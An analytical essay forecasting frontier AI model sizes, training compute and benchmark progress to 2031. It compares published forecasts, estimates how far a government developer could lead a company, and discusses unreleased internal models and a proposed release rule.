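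Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could claim that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. That claim is hard to defend once internal models are included.

The gap between the models companies hold and the models their chips could train is probably larger. Nesov estimates that a leading AI company had 1 to 2 gigawatts of its own computing capacity at the end of 2025 and used about 0.3 gigawatts for three months to pretrain its largest model. Using all its capacity for those three months would have provided three to seven times as much compute, equal to 9 to 15 months of growth at 4.6-fold a year. The company had good reason not to do this, because it would have had to stop running experiments and serving customers on those chips.

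### Erdil's two forecasts

In December 2024, Erdil expected the next generation of models in the first half of 2025 and gave an 80% chance that most of them would have more parameters than GPT-4. He gave about a 60% chance that frontier models would grow less than tenfold over the three years after that.

The first forecast was probably wrong. Several developers that released strong models in that half-year disclosed sizes far below GPT-4's reported 1.8 trillion parameters: 671 billion for DeepSeek-R1, 400 billion for Llama 4 Maverick and 235 billion for the largest Qwen3. Behemoth was slightly larger than GPT-4, but Meta never released it. Nesov thinks OpenAI built both o3 and GPT-5.1 on the pretrained model behind GPT-4o, which Erdil estimated at about 200 billion parameters. Still, GPT-4.5 may have been larger than GPT-4, and Anthropic and Google haven't disclosed the sizes of Claude Opus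 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so outsiders can't be sure how most of that generation compared with GPT-4 in size.

Erdil was right that frontier models wouldn't keep shrinking, but the return to very large models seems to have come about a year later than he expected.

His second forecast runs until about mid-2028. Whether models have already grown tenfold depends on the starting size. If the early-2025 generation was about as large as GPT-4, tenfold growth means 18 trillion parameters, well above Nesov's guess of 10 trillion for Mythos 5. But if the best models then had about 400 billion parameters, as Erdil estimates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the threshold is 4 trillion, which Mythos 5 passed in about a year if Nesov's guess is right.

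Erdil doubted that customers would pay for much larger models. He estimated that a company could serve a 100-trillion-parameter model on 2024 hardware for about $3,000 per million output tokens, at 10 to 20 tokens a second. He guessed that most customers would do better with a model of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that reasoned for longer. Nesov expects much better hardware to change this, and suggests that a 240-trillion-parameter model in 2028 might cost customers $165 per million output tokens or less. If companies sell such a model by mid-2028, Erdil's second forecast will be wrong whichever starting point is used.

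### Why scores can rise while size does not

Test scores are a better basis for forecasts than model sizes because outsiders can test any model on sale. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The highest score among models without reasoning training rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The highest score among reasoning models rose by 14 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

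Some of the gain clearly did not come from making models larger. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by further training V3, so the two have the same number of parameters, but V3 scored 133.1 and R1 scored 139.7 a month later. That 6.6-point difference is more than a year of progress at the older rate. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of its 235-billion-parameter Qwen3. The version that reasons before answering scored 144.8, and the other scored 139.0.

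Developers can also improve the training text and methods. Epoch AI separately estimates that each year, better algorithms improve models as much as tripling the training compute would, with a plausible range of two to six times. A company that kept its model's size and training compute fixed would still progress at that rate.

Reasoning may not explain the whole acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration in the index to April 2024, five months before o1-mini. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions, but also notes that it has little data from before reasoning models. The index is probably a better guide than WeirdML for forecasting what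 an agency could do with unlimited attempts.

The index can also fail to reflect what happens inside companies. By mid-August 2026, the reasoning trend had reached 164.5, while the best released model was still Fable 5, at 162.5. That shortfall is within the margin of error, but the public scores did not show the acceleration that METR would later report from inside Anthropic.

### Nesov's projection to 2031

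Nesov tries to avoid extending a line through released models. He starts from the chips companies are likely to have and works out the largest model they could train and serve. He assumes three months of pretraining with 8-bit numbers, at 40% of the chips' theoretical speed. If C is the resulting training compute and r is the best number of training tokens per active parameter, the number of active parameters is

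N = √(C / 6r)

He takes r, the number of training tokens per active parameter, as 120 for a model with a sparsity ratio (total to active parameters) of 8 to 1, and 240 for one with a ratio of 30 to 1. At 8 to 1, training compute of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 gives a model with 1.3 trillion active parameters and about 10 trillion in total.

From 2027, the calculation requires more text than he thinks exists. He assumes that 200 trillion unique tokens are available, and he divides any shortfall equally between repeating the text and enlarging the model. In 2028, for example, the formula requires 3.7 trillion active parameters and 900 trillion tokens, 4.5 times the supply. He therefore multiplies the active parameters by the square root of 4.5, which gives 7.9 trillion, and assumes the developer trains on the text 2.1 times.

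The last column of the table shows the largest model that the hardware could serve at up to 80 tokens a second per user, with parameters stored at 4 bits.

| Year | Power for pretraining | Training FLOP | Active parameters | Total parameters | Limit from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 GW | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion | 20 trillion |
| 2027 | 1 GW | 6 × 10²⁷ | 3.8 trillion | 30 trillion | 83 trillion |
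| 2028 | 3 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion | 442 trillion |
| 2029 | 5 GW | 8 × 10²⁸ | 22 trillion | 650 trillion | 1,700 trillion |
| 2030 | 7 GW | 1 × 10²⁹ | 26 trillion | 790 trillion | 2,900 trillion |
| 2031 | 11 GW | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 48 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 2,900 trillion or more |

Much of the jump from 10 to 240 trillion total parameters comes from the assumed change in sparsity. If companies stayed at 8 to 1, the same method would give about 75 trillion in 2028. The jump also depends on hardware arriving on time. One reader objected that NVIDIA's larger racks may be late, and without them the limit would stay near 83 trillion.

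Other readers questioned the supply of text and the value of r. Companies may have far more than 200 trillion tokens once they count images, video and code from their users. With four times as many tokens, the 2028 model would be about half as large. One reader also argued that the best r rises with training compute, citing experiments in which the Chinchilla formula fits poorly at both ends of the range. Nesov replied that those experiments stop at about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and that he expects the ratio to be fairly stable. The dispute over r has a limited effect on the estimated model size, because doubling r makes the model only 16% smaller when text is scarce.

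Nesov grants that extra sparsity helps less when text is scarce, and that a new kind of model could make the projection irrelevant. He also expects less from the larger models than their size suggests, and guesses that the 2028 model will be better than the 2026 one by about as much as Mythos 5 is better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.1. Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, scores 13 to 16 points above those two models on Epoch AI's index, which is about one year of progress at the current rate. If he is right, larger pretraining runs would supply only about half of the progress needed to stay on trend over two years, and other improvements would have to supply the rest.

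Nesov projects that training compute will replace serving hardware as the limit on model size from 2028 onwards. If he is right, the best models on sale will become a better guide to what a government with the same chips would build.

### How far ahead a developer without customers could be

If a government had the same chips, text and methods as a leading company but didn't care what its model cost to serve, it would have up to three advantages.

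It could train its model at the compute-optimal size. If the company overtrains as much as in Sardana and colleagues' example of a 13.6-billion-parameter model, this is equivalent to using 1.29 times as much training compute.

It could also build a sparser model than the company can serve quickly. Nesov credits a ratio of 30 to 1 with about twice the training efficiency of 8 to 1. With 2026 compute, such a model would have about 30 trillion total parameters, too many for one GB300 rack at his target speed, but analysts who can wait wouldn't mind. (Sarkar and colleagues' formula gives a smaller gain of about 1.7 times for a similar change.)

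Finally, the government could train on the chips that the company uses to serve customers. If serving takes 44% of the company's compute, as in the earlier estimate for OpenAI, the government would have 1.8 times as much compute as the company for everything else.

The table converts these gains into time in two ways. The first uses only the 4.6-fold yearly growth in training compute. The second adds the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, so companies' effective compute grows about 14-fold a year. The second is the better measure of a lead in capability, because companies would also improve their algorithms while catching up on compute.

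| Advantage | Gain in training compute | Months of compute growth | Months of growth in compute and methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal size | 1.3× | 2 | 1 |
| Sparsity of 30 to 1 instead of 8 to 1 | 2× | 5 | 3 |
| No customers to serve | 1.8× | 5 | 3 |
| All three | 4.6× | 12 | 7 |

Seven months is a generous estimate. Nesov thinks the largest 2026 models are already close to compute-optimal, which would remove the first advantage. A government that ran thousands of agents would lose most of the third. Model design alone would then put the government about three months ahead.

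The lead could have been larger in 2024. Nesov guesses that GPT-4o was so far below the compute-optimal size that OpenAI could have matched its performance with a compute-optimal model trained on a third of the compute. By the second measure, the choice of a smaller model would account for about five months of the lead.

Growth rates are uncertain too. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists a newer Epoch AI estimate that global AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, which means it grows 3.3-fold a year. If the largest training runs grew at that rate, the 12-month figure in the table would become 15 months.

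### Larger sources of uncertainty

A government's budget matters much more than how it designs its model. Apertus used about 0.5% of the training compute that Nesov assumes for a 2026 flagship, which puts it three and a half years behind if compute grows 4.6-fold a year. Berg and Ho's Apollo-sized project could carry out a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 90 times Nesov's 2026 figure. But a project that bought its own chips could not start that run before late 2029, when Nesov expects companies to be using nearly as much compute.

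Company budgets are uncertain as well. Epoch AI's scenarios for the most expensive training cluster in 2030 range from $30 billion to $1 trillion. At the same price per unit, that is a 33-fold difference in compute, or more than two years of compute growth.

Matching the leading companies' chips wouldn't guarantee a government equally good methods either. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't make up the difference by copying innovations or training on the leaders' outputs, partly because most of a leading company's compute goes to experiments. A government that bought the chips but started a year behind in methods would lose a factor of three, more than it could gain from either a better model size or greater sparsity.

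Researchers also disagree about what is driving the acceleration inside Anthropic. According to Lorica, METR tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half after accounting for the extra research compute a company would buy to supply its faster researchers. If he is right, a government would need a great deal of research compute to keep pace, even with the same AI assistants.

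Unreleased models add to forecasters' uncertainty. METR estimates that a year of work inside Anthropic produces between 1.1 and 2.9 years of progress at the old pace. That is a gap of about 22 months, compared with one or two for moderate overtraining. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, as saying that access to Astra before its general release let his team move some plans forward by six months. Sottiaux has a commercial interest in this productivity claim, but if it is accurate, a forecaster watching only public models would have seen none of the effect until later.

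The gap between the models AI labs have and the models they release may widen. *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) relays an Axios report that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their most capable models. Some of the debate is about whether to keep future models for internal use only.

*Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) proposes barring a company from using a model to build its successor until the public has been able to use the model for at least 90 days. Forecasters would then see each model before it contributed to the next one. They would learn nothing from the rule about a classified government model unless the government agreed to release it.
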